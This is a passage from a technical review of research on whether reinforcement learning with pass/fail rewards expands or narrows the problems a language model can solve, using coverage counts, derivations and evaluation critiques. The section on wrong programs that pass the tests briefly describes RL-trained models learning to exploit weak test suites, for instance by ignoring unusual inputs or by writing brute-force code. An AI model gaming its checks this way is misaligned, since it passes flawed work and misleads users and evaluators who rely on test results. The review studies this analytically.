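*The Invisible Leash?*, which first appeared in July 2025, is the most thorough test of whether ProRL expands coverage. Four of ProRL's eight authors also worked on it. Its subtitle was originally "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin", but "May Not" was changed to "May or May Not" in the revised version.

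Wu and colleagues sort problems into the four groups introduced earlier, which they call preservation (solved by both models), expansion (gained), shrinkage (lost) and out of support (solved by neither). For the ProRL models, they allowed 8,192 attempts at each mathematics problem and 2,048 at each of the other problems, which cover science, logic, language, factual questions and code.

| | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
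|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1, mathematics | 1,355 | 5 | 56 | 131 |
| ProRL v1, other domains | 1,045 | 31 | 107 | 674 |
| ProRL v2, mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| ProRL v2, other domains | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

ProRL v2 solved 48 questions that its starting model could not, but failed on 175 that the starting model could solve, a net loss of about 5%. It kept 93% of the questions its starting model could solve, and only 2% of the questions it solved were new. Every other model that Wu and colleagues tested also lost more questions than it gained overall, although the differences were tiny for the 14-billion-parameter models. One of those gained 8 questions and lost 23 out of about 2,950.

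Some of the losses provide little evidence about reasoning. On a test of factual recall, ProRL v1 gained 3 questions and lost 26, but there is little reason to expect practice at puzzles and programming to teach a model facts. However, ProRL v1 also had losses in mathematics, which made up almost a third of the training problems. On the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3% of the problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL v1 solved 83.3%.

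These totals are for established benchmarks and don't include the Reasoning Gym puzzles, where expansion should be easiest to find.

### Puzzle families with lasting gains

Wu and colleagues took puzzles that ProRL had described as hard for the starting model and plotted coverage against the number of attempts. A selection of their results shows how differently the curves for the starting and trained models can end. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

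| Puzzle | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest budget | Starting model, largest budget | ProRL, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | 12.0 | 96.0 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Dice probabilities | 0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 |
| arc_1d | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2,048 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| boxnet | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
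| Family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100 | 88.0 |
| Leg counting | 4.0 | 28.0 | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 |

In graph colouring, the model must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. On the hard version, ProRL is eight times as accurate as the base model on one attempt, but their coverage is the same. By the definitions used here, that improvement is entirely sharpening. On family relationships and leg counting, ProRL is far ahead with few attempts but behind with many.

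Wu and colleagues count three puzzles as examples of expansion, but their curves don't all support this equally. On 20-vertex graph colouring, the starting model's coverage rises from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096, so it would probably catch up with ProRL soon after. On arc_1d, where the model transforms rows of digits, ProRL's lead narrows from 23 points at 64 attempts to 11 at 2,048. Boxnet provides the best evidence in the comparison that RL put solutions within reach that ordinary sampling would not have found, because it is the only one of the three where the lead shows no sign of closing. The lead is 7 points at one attempt, moves between about 11 and 15 from four attempts onward, and is still nearly 15 at 16,384.

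Wu and colleagues think better formatting could account for some of the gain even on boxnet, although they rewrote the prompts and cleaned up the answers so that formatting mistakes would count less. Boxnet answers must be lists in JSON, a strict data format, and the starting model often produced something slightly different. Their other hypothesis is that a solution may need several operations that the starting model performs only some of the time, and RL could make each one reliable enough for them all to succeed together. If a task needs ten operations and each works half the time, about one attempt in a thousand produces a full solution. If each works 90% of the time, about one in three does. The model would have learned no new individual skill, but it would have gained the ability to solve the problem in a reasonable number of attempts.

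### Coverage as training continues

If ProRL is right about the effect of training length, gains should grow faster than losses as training continues. Between v1 and v2, the total number of questions gained rose from 36 to 48 and the total lost rose from 163 to 175, so the net loss stayed at 127. This is only a rough test because the training recipe also changed between versions, but it offers no sign that the extra training improved coverage.

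Wu and colleagues also followed a single run, but only on mathematics. They trained ProRL's starting model for 300 steps with DAPO, the algorithm from which ProRL took its decoupled clipping and dynamic sampling, and measured coverage at 256 attempts every 30 steps. On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 contest problems, coverage fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. Compared with the starting model, the trained model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 at step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 at step 300. On two other benchmarks, coverage rose slightly partway through and then fell below where it began, so expansion can be temporary. Defenders of ProRL could fairly answer that 300 steps is the kind of short run they object to, and nobody has published the same counts for checkpoints from ProRL's own run.

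ProRL's safeguards did prevent entropy collapse. In mathematics, Wu and colleagues found that the model's average uncertainty about each token rose from 0.44 to 0.52 after training, whereas it fell in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter RL models they examined. But the entropy of the ProRL model's final answers, which measures how widely 32 attempts at a question were spread over different answers, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. The model was varying its wording or its reasoning while converging on the same answers. That is desirable when the answer is right, but preserving variety in tokens evidently doesn't guarantee coverage.

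*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts. It found that RL made some of them solvable, but that the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems as training went on. If overtraining lowers total coverage whether or not the model learns anything new, a fall in coverage can't show that it learned nothing, so gains should be counted separately. Those gains need to be compared with a control, because even an unchanged model will solve some previously failed problems by luck when tested again.

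### What the counts show for code

Wu and colleagues reported separate coding results for ProRL v1 but not v2. They also compared two 7-billion-parameter RL models, AceReason-Nemotron and Skywork-OR1, with the distilled model both started from. Every model had 2,048 attempts per problem.

| RL model | Problem set | Both solve | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5B) | LiveCodeBench v5 | 129 | 10 | 21 | 163 |
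| ProRL v1 (1.5B) | LiveCodeBench v6 | 54 | 1 | 3 | 73 |
| ProRL v1 (1.5B) | LiveBench coding | 67 | 5 | 13 | 43 |
| AceReason (7B) | LiveCodeBench v5 | 197 | 5 | 6 | 115 |
| AceReason (7B) | LiveCodeBench v6 | 82 | 1 | 2 | 46 |
| Skywork (7B) | LiveCodeBench v5 | 196 | 5 | 7 | 115 |
| Skywork (7B) | LiveCodeBench v6 | 80 | 2 | 4 | 45 |

On LiveCodeBench v5, ProRL's coverage fell from 46.4% to 43.0%. It solved 10 of the 173 problems its starting model couldn't solve, but failed to solve 21 of the 150 it could. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least 21 of these 31 changes would be losses only about 3.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence that coverage shrinks in code than the five changed problems Yue and colleagues listed. For the 7-billion-parameter models, gains and losses are close enough that coverage may not have changed.

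ProRL nevertheless does best on code in this comparison. The three coding sets contain 17% of the questions but account for 16 of the 36 gains. ProRL v1 lost 2.3 coding problems for each one it gained, compared with 6.3 on the other sets. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench may share some problems, which would make these proportions less exact. Gains make up 7% of the problems it solved on LiveCodeBench v5, compared with 1.5% overall.

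The starting model might have solved some of the ten gained problems with more attempts. After 2,048 failures on a problem, one can be 95% confident only that the model's chance of solving it is below about 1 in 680 per attempt. On the dice puzzles, the starting model's coverage rose from 54% at 2,048 attempts to 100% at 8,192, but Wu and colleagues didn't extend the coding comparison that far. Some of the ten gains may therefore come from sharpening very rare solutions, or from luck.

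Prolonged training clearly makes a model better at solving coding problems in a single attempt, and BroRL shows that this improvement can continue past an apparent plateau. The evidence only partly supports the claim that prolonged training also extends the set of coding problems a model can solve. ProRL v1 solved some problems that its starting model failed in all 2,048 attempts, but it failed about twice as many that the starting model had solved. The published coding scores for ProRL v2 and the BroRL model measure only single attempts, so it is unknown whether either has a better ratio of gained to lost problems.

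## Why pass/fail training favours solutions that are already likely

In the ProRL counts, RL gained a few coding problems and lost about twice as many. The training algorithm, GRPO, partly explains this pattern. It learns only from programs the model writes, so it learns far more often from likely programs than from unlikely ones. Researchers disagree about whether this limits what training can add.

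### How often training meets a rare solution

Under the full-pass reward, the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. The chance that a group contains at least one success is pass@k, where k is the group size.

| Success probability per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 rollouts | Chance of a success in 512 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 15% | 99% |
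| 0.001 | 1.6% | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 5% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 0.05% |

BroRL used groups of 512 rollouts, which make a rare solution much more likely to appear on each visit to a problem but don't increase the number of successes per rollout. A solution with probability 0.001 has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 512 rollouts, whether they are sampled as one group or as 32 groups of 16.

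The number of attempts over the whole run therefore matters too. In the 450-step mathematics run by Yue and colleagues, the model attempted each training problem roughly 230 times (8 rollouts on each of about 29 occasions). If its chance of solving a problem had stayed at 0.001 per attempt, there would have been only a 21% chance of at least one success. Training on related problems could raise the model's chance per attempt, so the 21% figure is probably too low for problems that resemble easier ones.

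### What an ideal update would do

A low starting probability need not be permanent. Wu and colleagues work out what RL would do to a single prompt if it could reach the best possible result. Let q be the starting model's distribution over programs, π the trained model's distribution, and R the full-pass reward. RL with a KL penalty maximises the average, over programs drawn from π, of

R − (1/β) log(π/q)

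A larger β means a weaker penalty. Since R equals (1/β) log e^(βR), this is the same as maximising the average of

(1/β) log(q e^(βR) / π)

The average is largest when π is proportional to q e^(βR). In other words, the ideal update multiplies the weight of every correct program by e^β, leaves the weight of every wrong program alone, and rescales so that the total is 1. If the starting model succeeds with probability c, the trained model succeeds with probability

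e^β c / (1 − c + e^β c)

The update multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e^β, so a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. If e^β is 1,000, a success probability of 0.1 becomes 0.99 and one of 0.001 becomes 0.5. A chance of one in a million becomes about one in a thousand, which raises pass@256 from 0.03% to about 23%.

The main obstacle is that a training run has to sample a correct program before it can reinforce it, whereas the ideal update takes account of every correct program, however improbable. The penalties in actual runs are far too weak to matter as much. Taken at face value, DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 corresponds to β = 1,000, and e^1000 is about 10^434. That figure isn't literal, because GRPO applies the penalty token by token and rescales the rewards.

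This derivation can support either side. It implies that RL can't produce a solution to which the starting model gives zero probability. But the softmax function that produces a language model's probabilities never outputs exactly zero, so this strict limit excludes nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore call a problem accessible if the model's chance of solving it exceeds a positive threshold ε. Whatever the threshold, the ideal update can make new problems accessible and never makes an accessible one inaccessible. Only experiments can show whether real training comes close to this.

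Evaluations can reduce a solution's probability to exactly zero, though. Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both used top-p sampling with a cutoff of 0.95, which keeps the most probable tokens until they account for 95% of the probability and discards the rest. A model can't produce a solution that needs a discarded token, however many attempts it gets, so RL that makes the token probable enough to be kept would count as expansion.

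### Why ordinary updates favour common solutions

The ideal update multiplies all correct programs by the same factor, so a rare correct method keeps its share relative to a common one. An ordinary gradient step doesn't preserve that balance. Consider a simplified model that has one adjustable score for each program and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Following the gradient of the expected reward changes the score of program i at a rate of

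π_i × (R_i − average reward)

Suppose one correct program has probability 0.2, another has probability 0.001, and every other program fails. The average reward is 0.201, so the two correct programs' scores rise at rates of 0.16 and 0.0008. The common solution's score rises 200 times as fast because training samples that solution 200 times as often. Its lead grows as it becomes more common. A real network shares its parameters among all programs, which blurs the effect, but a pass/fail reward does not counteract it, because both programs pass and get a reward of 1.

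Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* that giving every token in a rollout the same credit creates noise, but that this noise cancels over many rollouts. Over a whole run, they argue, the model may mainly learn patterns that recur in successful answers, because rare patterns are too faint to learn. They also prove that, while a model's weights stay near their initial values, GRPO's update keeps pointing roughly in one fixed direction, which is the average gradient of the responses that succeeded before training. Responses that had almost no chance of succeeding contribute almost nothing to that average.

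Their experiments fit this account. In one run, for over 70% of the weights, a straight line explained more than 70% of the variation. For supervised fine-tuning of the same model, the typical figure was around 40%. The pattern held across 13 combinations of model, data, algorithm and settings, including one with a different optimizer.

Later training seems mostly to extend what earlier training began, but the evidence doesn't rule out the discovery of new solutions. The error term in the proof grows as the weights move, so the result is least informative about long runs such as ProRL's. Wang and colleagues also tracked output probabilities on text that the starting model had written, which was unlikely to contain new solutions. A model can also develop new behaviour even if its weights move in a straight line.

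### Why a model loses problems it could solve

When the ideal update is applied to each problem separately, it never lowers the chance of success, so it never lowers pass@k. In the earlier two-problem example, the chance of solving problem B could only have risen from 0.01. Shrinkage must therefore come from the ways real training differs from this ideal.

A single set of weights serves every problem, so an update that makes a method more probable on one problem also makes it more probable on others, including some where it fails. Wu and colleagues offer indirect evidence from mathematics. They took reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4 had written for AIME 2024 problems and measured its perplexity under the starting model and under ProRL. On problems that neither model solved, perplexity rose from 8.76 to 14.91, which makes each token about 1.7 times less likely on average. Part of this rise could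 be due to style, but on OlympiadBench problems that only ProRL solved, the perplexity of Sonnet 4's reasoning fell from 1.65 to 1.38. That comparison rests on only a handful of problems.

Shared weights can't be the whole explanation, because supervised fine-tuning changes shared weights too. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with RL using DAPO, then compared each trained model with the starting model at 256 attempts per problem.

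| Benchmark (mathematics) | Fine-tuning: gained | Fine-tuning: lost | RL: gained | RL: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 28 | 18 | 12 | 34 |
| OlympiadBench | 49 | 25 | 25 | 61 |

After training with either method, the model could no longer solve some problems it had solved before, so some forgetting seems to come with any further training. But RL lost about twice as many problems as fine-tuning and gained about half as many new ones. As with distillation, this is probably because fine-tuning uses text from outside the model. RL still scored higher on a single attempt at Minerva, with 40.8% against 36.0% for fine-tuning.

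The other likely cause is the fall in diversity. An RL-trained model that concentrates on fewer methods is less likely to try the unusual one that a particular problem needs. This seems to explain only part of the loss, because in Yue and colleagues' temperature experiment the RL model's coverage stayed lower even when its token entropy matched the starting model's.

Raising the sampling temperature may be the wrong way to restore the variety that RL removed. It flattens the token probabilities without changing their order, so if RL has pushed the opening of a useful method below several alternatives, the extra randomness spreads across all of them. Token entropy is also a poor measure of how varied the answers are. In a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, Wu and colleagues found that token entropy rose from 0.18 to 0.29 while the entropy of the final mathematics answers fell from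 1.61 to 0.61. They had found the same pattern in ProRL.

The top-p cutoff may exaggerate the losses. If RL raises the probability of the most likely token at some step from 90% to 96%, a cutoff of 95% removes every alternative, although the model still gives them a combined probability of 4%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they compared complete training recipes, and that finding which component causes the losses would require changing the components one at a time.

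### Sharpening without training

If RL only sharpens what a model already does, a better way of sampling from the base model might produce the same gains. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power α and then rescales. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

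The power distribution differs from low-temperature sampling, which sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose a model can open a program in two ways. Opening A has probability 0.4 and leads to one complete program. Opening B has probability 0.6 and leads to three complete programs with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling squares the probabilities of the openings, giving weights of 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so it favours B. The power distribution squares the probabilities of the complete programs, so each opening's weight depends on the programs it leads to. A gets 0.16 and B gets 3 × 0.04 = 0.12, so the power distribution favours A.

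Computing the power distribution exactly would require adding up every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their sampler writes a block of text, picks a random position, and rewrites everything after it. It accepts or rejects the new version based on its probability under the model, without running any tests. After several rewrites, it moves on to the next block. With the usual 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, it generates around 40 times as many tokens as an ordinary response. "Single-shot" here means only that the user receives one answer.

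Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matches GRPO on mathematics and beats it on HumanEval. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) lists HumanEval scores of 62.2%, 57.3% and 47.0% for Karan and Du's sampler on three models. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using a faster version that mainly rewrites the parts where the model is uncertain.

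In Karan and Du's comparison, sharpening beat GRPO models on HumanEval, though those models had been trained on mathematics, not code. The result shows that sharpening improves a model's programs without further training, but leaves open whether it can match RL with an execution reward.

A later test in mathematics was much less favourable. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared power sampling with GRPO on Qwen3-4B-Base. The figures are percentages of problems solved on one attempt.

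| Benchmark (mathematics) | Starting model, ordinary sampling | Starting model, power sampling | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |

Even the gain on AIME 2025 nearly disappears against the simpler baseline of always choosing the most probable token, which scores 13.3%. The sampler also worked poorly on long answers. On AIME, the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, so the results may be poor partly because the sampler failed to reach the power distribution.

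Zhang and colleagues then let the starting model write the answers, but used the RL model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of RL's single-attempt gain on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the starting model to begin with "Alright", as the RL model usually does, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. Accuracy was 18.4% with the full substitution, but 14.7% when they kept that opening and used the starting model's first choice at the later points of disagreement.

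At a few important points, RL therefore makes the model prefer a token that the starting model ranked lower. This still fits sharpening as defined here, since the starting model may reach the same solution within a feasible number of attempts. But it counts against the narrower idea that RL merely exaggerates the starting model's preferences. The power distribution favours responses that were already likely, but on hard problems these can be wrong, and RL rewards correct responses.

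The mixed decoder also solved 67.5% of the AIME problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. Running both models at every step thus seems to keep much of RL's accuracy while narrowing the range of solutions less.

### Rewarding a group for its best attempts

Trainers can also change the objective so that repeating a common solution earns less reward. GRPO gives the most weight to problems of middling difficulty. In a group of 16 rollouts, the absolute advantages sum to 16 when half pass but only 7.7 when one passes. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies the pass rate at which this sum peaks as a key factor in training, and uses pass@k as the reward. It reports that this makes a model's outputs more varied, which improves its accuracy.

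*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) derives a way to maximise the probability that at least one of k attempts passes, for any k up to the group size. For a problem with success probability p, ordinary RL maximises p, while this method maximises 1 − (1 − p)^k. The slope of that curve is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, a small improvement on a problem solved 1% of the time therefore counts about 7.5 times as much as under ordinary RL, while one on a problem solved half the time counts a sixteenth as much.

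The gradient estimate averages over every way of choosing k rollouts from the group. In the version used in the experiments, a correct program receives credit only from selections in which it is the only correct one. With 16 rollouts and k = 8, a lone success receives 0.5. If four rollouts succeed, each receives 0.06, and if eight succeed, each receives 0.0006. A solution therefore soon gets almost no further reinforcement once it is common.

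For code, Walder and Karkhanis trained on MBPP with a per-test reward and evaluated on HumanEval. When scores are fractional, a program's reward in each selection is the amount by which its score exceeds the best score among the others.

| Model | Objective during training | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@1 | 37.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | pass@8 | 35.8 | 71.9 |
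| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@1 | 67.4 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | pass@8 | 63.6 | 79.3 |

Training for pass@8 raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts by 10.9 points for Gemma and 6.5 for Llama, but lowered the share solved on a single attempt by 2.0 and 3.8 points. These differences are large compared with the standard errors over three training runs, all about one point or less. Directly rewarding higher entropy instead reached only 65.3% and 74.3% at 16 attempts. The single-attempt loss may be avoidable, since in another experiment, training with k = 8 for 1,500 steps and then switching to k = 1 improved pass@k without lowering pass@1.

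The usual objective therefore partly causes the narrowing, because it doesn't reward a model for keeping a second way of solving a problem. But the table can't show whether pass@8 training expands coverage beyond the starting model's, because it compares one kind of RL with another and sixteen attempts are too few to tell.

Under a full-pass reward, a model trained with pass@k still learns nothing from a group in which every program fails, because no selection contains a success. Pass@k training can help indirectly by keeping the model's outputs varied enough for a success to turn up. Walder and Karkhanis saw a similar effect on an easy set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which involve transforming coloured grids. Gemma 2 9B solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once during ordinary training, compared with 84% during pass@k training with k = 8. For code, a per-test reward addresses the problem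 more directly, as long as some of the failing programs pass more tests than others.

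## Whether success in many attempts is the right test of ability

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from counting the problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. This count includes any answer the checker accepts, even a lucky one, and leaves out problems that a few hundred more attempts might have solved. It also depends on what the starting model could already do, and researchers who get similar counts still disagree about how to interpret them.

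### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In mathematics, pass@k counts a correct final answer as a success even when the argument behind it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026; first appeared June 2025) gives an example from the 2024 AIME about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The base model Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and made a second mistake about where its diagonals cross, but still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

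Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K as an alternative, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the standard pass@k estimator but counts a response as correct only if the answer is right and a second language model approves the reasoning. Their judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, examined each solution three times. They report results for requiring one approval, a majority, or all three.

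They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-32B with RL on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up with the RL model and sometimes overtook it, as Yue and colleagues had found. But on CoT-Pass@K, the RL model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024 on two of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its advantage was much less clear on two easier benchmarks, where the base model already reasoned correctly given enough attempts, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

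The result depends on the judge's ability to recognise bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by damaging, in controlled ways, 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of solutions that each judge approved by majority vote.

| Judge | Unedited | One number in the reasoning changed | Only the final answer changed | Answer changed throughout |
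|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge used by Wen and colleagues | 90 | 92 | 71 | 62 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98 | 98 | 34 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 93 | 93 | 18 | 25 |

None of the judges reacted to a wrong number in the middle of a solution. The two larger ones were more likely to approve a wrong answer when it appeared throughout the solution, so they seem mainly to check whether the reasoning agrees with the answer. The judge that Wen and colleagues used also approved most of the wrong answers. Asking it three times helps less than they suggest, because they assume in their calculation that its errors are independent, but a model that reads the same text three times is likely to repeat its mistakes.

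The edits were mild, and a lenient reader might forgive one wrong number as a slip. Taşaltı and colleagues also found that requiring the judges' approval lowered pass@64 by an average of 19.7 points for Qwen2.5 models, the family that Wen and colleagues studied, but by only 4.1 points for newer models. The judges are evidently detecting some difference in the older models' solutions, though it might be one of presentation. Wen and colleagues checked by hand some problems on which the judge had rejected every correct answer, and they agreed with the rejections. This check guards against unfair rejections, but it wouldn't reveal flawed solutions from the RL model that the judge had approved, so their AIME result is suggestive at best.

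*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) gives the opposite impression. It reports a manual check of randomly chosen outputs, in which valid reasoning supported most of the correct answers. But most correct answers in a random sample probably come from problems that the model solves often. The dispute is about problems that it solves once in hundreds of attempts, where luck could matter much more.

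### The AceReason-Nemotron comparison

Wen and colleagues use ordinary pass@k for coding problems because guessing is very unlikely to work in code. Their coding evidence therefore doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA project, trained two distilled models by RL, first on mathematics and then on 8,520 programming problems, rewarding only programs that passed every test. The researchers drew 1,024 responses to each problem in LiveCodeBench v6 from the 7-billion-parameter model and from its starting model. The RL model led by about 10% at every number of attempts, k, from 1 to 1,024. Wen and colleagues repeated the comparison on six versions of LiveCodeBench and found clear improvements on most of them. On v6, they also found a lead that persisted as k grew for Skywork-OR1-7B, which started from the same distilled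 model. At large k, it outperformed that model only on medium and hard problems.

These are the strongest published results for expansion in code, but they conflict with the counts by Wu and colleagues, in which both models lost slightly more problems than they gained. Wu and colleagues used 131 problems from LiveCodeBench v6, so a ten-point lead would be about 13 problems. Their evaluation allowed twice as many attempts, but the extra attempts are unlikely to erase such a steady lead, so the evaluations probably differed in some other way.

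One possible explanation for the conflict over AceReason is the limit on response length. Chen, Yang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. In mathematics, Taşaltı and colleagues found that raising the limit from about 16,000 to 65,000 tokens increased pass@64 on the 2026 AIME from 40.0% to 96.7%. The lower limit had cut off more than 80% of the models' responses. If a limit cuts off one model more often than the other, a comparison of their coverage partly measures how long their answers are. It is unknown whether this explains the conflict over AceReason.

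Even if the ten-point lead is right, we can't attribute all of it to execution rewards. Training on mathematics alone raised single-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6 from 34.1% to 37.6%, and training on code then raised it to 44.1%. Chen, Yang and colleagues compared coverage for the starting and final models, so their curves combine the effects of both stages.

### Wrong programs that pass the tests

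Even if wrong programs rarely pass the tests, the chance that at least one passes can be large over many attempts. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but one attempt in a thousand produces a wrong program that passes. The problem has a 12% chance of being counted as solved with 128 attempts, and a 64% chance with 1,024. If one attempt in a hundred passes wrongly, the chance with 128 attempts is 72%. A test set can therefore measure single-attempt accuracy well enough and still badly inflate coverage.

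Gaps in the tests could favor either model. The starting model's programs are usually more varied, so it may be more likely to produce a wrong program that passes by chance. But an RL model that trained on weak tests may have learned to write programs that exploit such gaps.

An argument by Wen and colleagues about mathematics shows how weak tests would affect training. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound attempt gets the reward, and β the chance that an unsound one does. If the groups are large, the average GRPO advantage of a sound attempt is

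(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so rewarding results alone should still favour sound reasoning. The same holds for programs if "sound" means that the algorithm is correct. Say 20% of attempts use a correct algorithm and 90% of those pass. If 10% of the other attempts also pass, a correct algorithm has an average advantage of +1.46. If weak tests let 60% of the others pass, this falls to +0.51. Training still pushes in the right direction, but about a third as hard.

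Weak tests can make a model worse during training. When Chen, Yang and colleagues mixed problems with weak tests into their training data, accuracy on the evaluation set dropped suddenly partway through the run. They suspect that the model had learned to ignore unusual inputs, or to write brute-force programs that would be too slow under stricter tests. They also report that some incorrect programs pass all the selected tests in DeepCoder's training set but fail the official ones.

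False passes in code are easier to detect than lucky answers in mathematics, because evaluators can rerun every passing program on a stricter set of tests.

### What a run of failures rules out

Setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% gives the highest success rate p that n failures leave plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this is roughly 3/n. The last column below shows how often a group of 16 training rollouts would contain at least one success at that rate.

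| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Groups of 16 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% | 53% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 31% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 4.6% |
| 2,048 | 0.15% | 2.3% |

A problem that a model fails 128 times could therefore still provide a training signal in almost a third of groups. Chen, Yang and colleagues report that RL made 30 more problems solvable on LiveCodeBench v5 and 23 more on v6, judging by 64 attempts per problem. For any one of these problems, 64 failures don't show whether the model lacked a solution or had one that ordinary RL would have sampled and reinforced.

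*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects that success at very large k mostly reflects the number of tries. It proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's attempts are correct. In the earlier two-problem example, the starting model solved A in 10% of attempts and B in 1%, while the trained model solved A in 90% and never solved B. At τ = 0.5, the starting model covers neither problem and the trained model covers A. At τ = 0.005, the starting model covers both and the trained model still covers only A. A threshold of 1% would also exclude random guessing on AIME. But choosing τ, like choosing k, requires deciding how rare a success can be and still count. A high threshold measures reliability, which both sides agree RL improves.

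Reusing samples can also create false gains and losses. Suppose a researcher selects problems that the starting model solved once in 256 attempts, then uses those same attempts to measure its coverage. The starting model will score 100% because of how the problems were chosen, so the RL model cannot score higher. On problems with a true success rate of 1 in 256, even an unchanged model would fail in all 256 new attempts 37% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) avoids this by using one set of responses to sort problems by difficulty and another to measure pass@256.

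The number of problems matters as much as the number of attempts. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared Qwen3-14B before and after RL on mathematics. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the model went from solving 20 to solving 19. A single problem with a success rate of 1 in 64 could easily account for this, because two evaluations of the same model, with 64 attempts each, would give different results on such a problem 46% of the time.

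Verma gives more weight to the ten problems that the base model failed, all of which the RL model failed too. But with only ten problems, the true rate of gains could still be as high as 26%. Verma calls the result decisive for that setup and used it to cancel a longer run, but acknowledges that 30 problems don't give a tight estimate and that ProRL's recipe remained untested. The experiment cost about three dollars, so a larger test would have been affordable.

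### What the starting model could already do

Part of an RL gain can come from learning when to stop writing. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Before training, all three answered the question and then went on to invent and answer new ones. The grader marked only the last answer, so a model could solve the problem and still get no credit.

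Graded on its last answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 20% before RL and 79% after. In another 41% of cases before RL, its first answer was correct but its last was not. Stopping after the first answer would therefore have raised the pre-RL score to about 61%, an increase roughly two thirds as large as the one after RL.

The other two models had less to gain from stopping. When first answers were counted as well, Llama-3.2-1B rose from 8% to 23% and Gemma-3-1B from 3% to 12%. Sullivan and Koller call this a clear sign of new behaviour. They also had other language models guess each final answer from part of the reasoning. These guesses were less accurate for the RL-trained Llama and Gemma models than for versions trained by supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

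RL evidently changed how the Llama and Gemma models wrote, but that isn't expansion as defined here. Sullivan and Koller measured accuracy on a single attempt. A model that averages 8% on one attempt may solve far more problems when given 256 attempts, so the whole rise from 8% to 23% could be sharpening.

Learning to stop, or to format an answer properly, mostly inflates gains at small k. A model that stops correctly a third of the time loses two thirds of its successes at k = 1 but almost none at k = 256. Format errors reduce coverage only if the starting model nearly always makes them, as may have happened on some of ProRL's puzzles.

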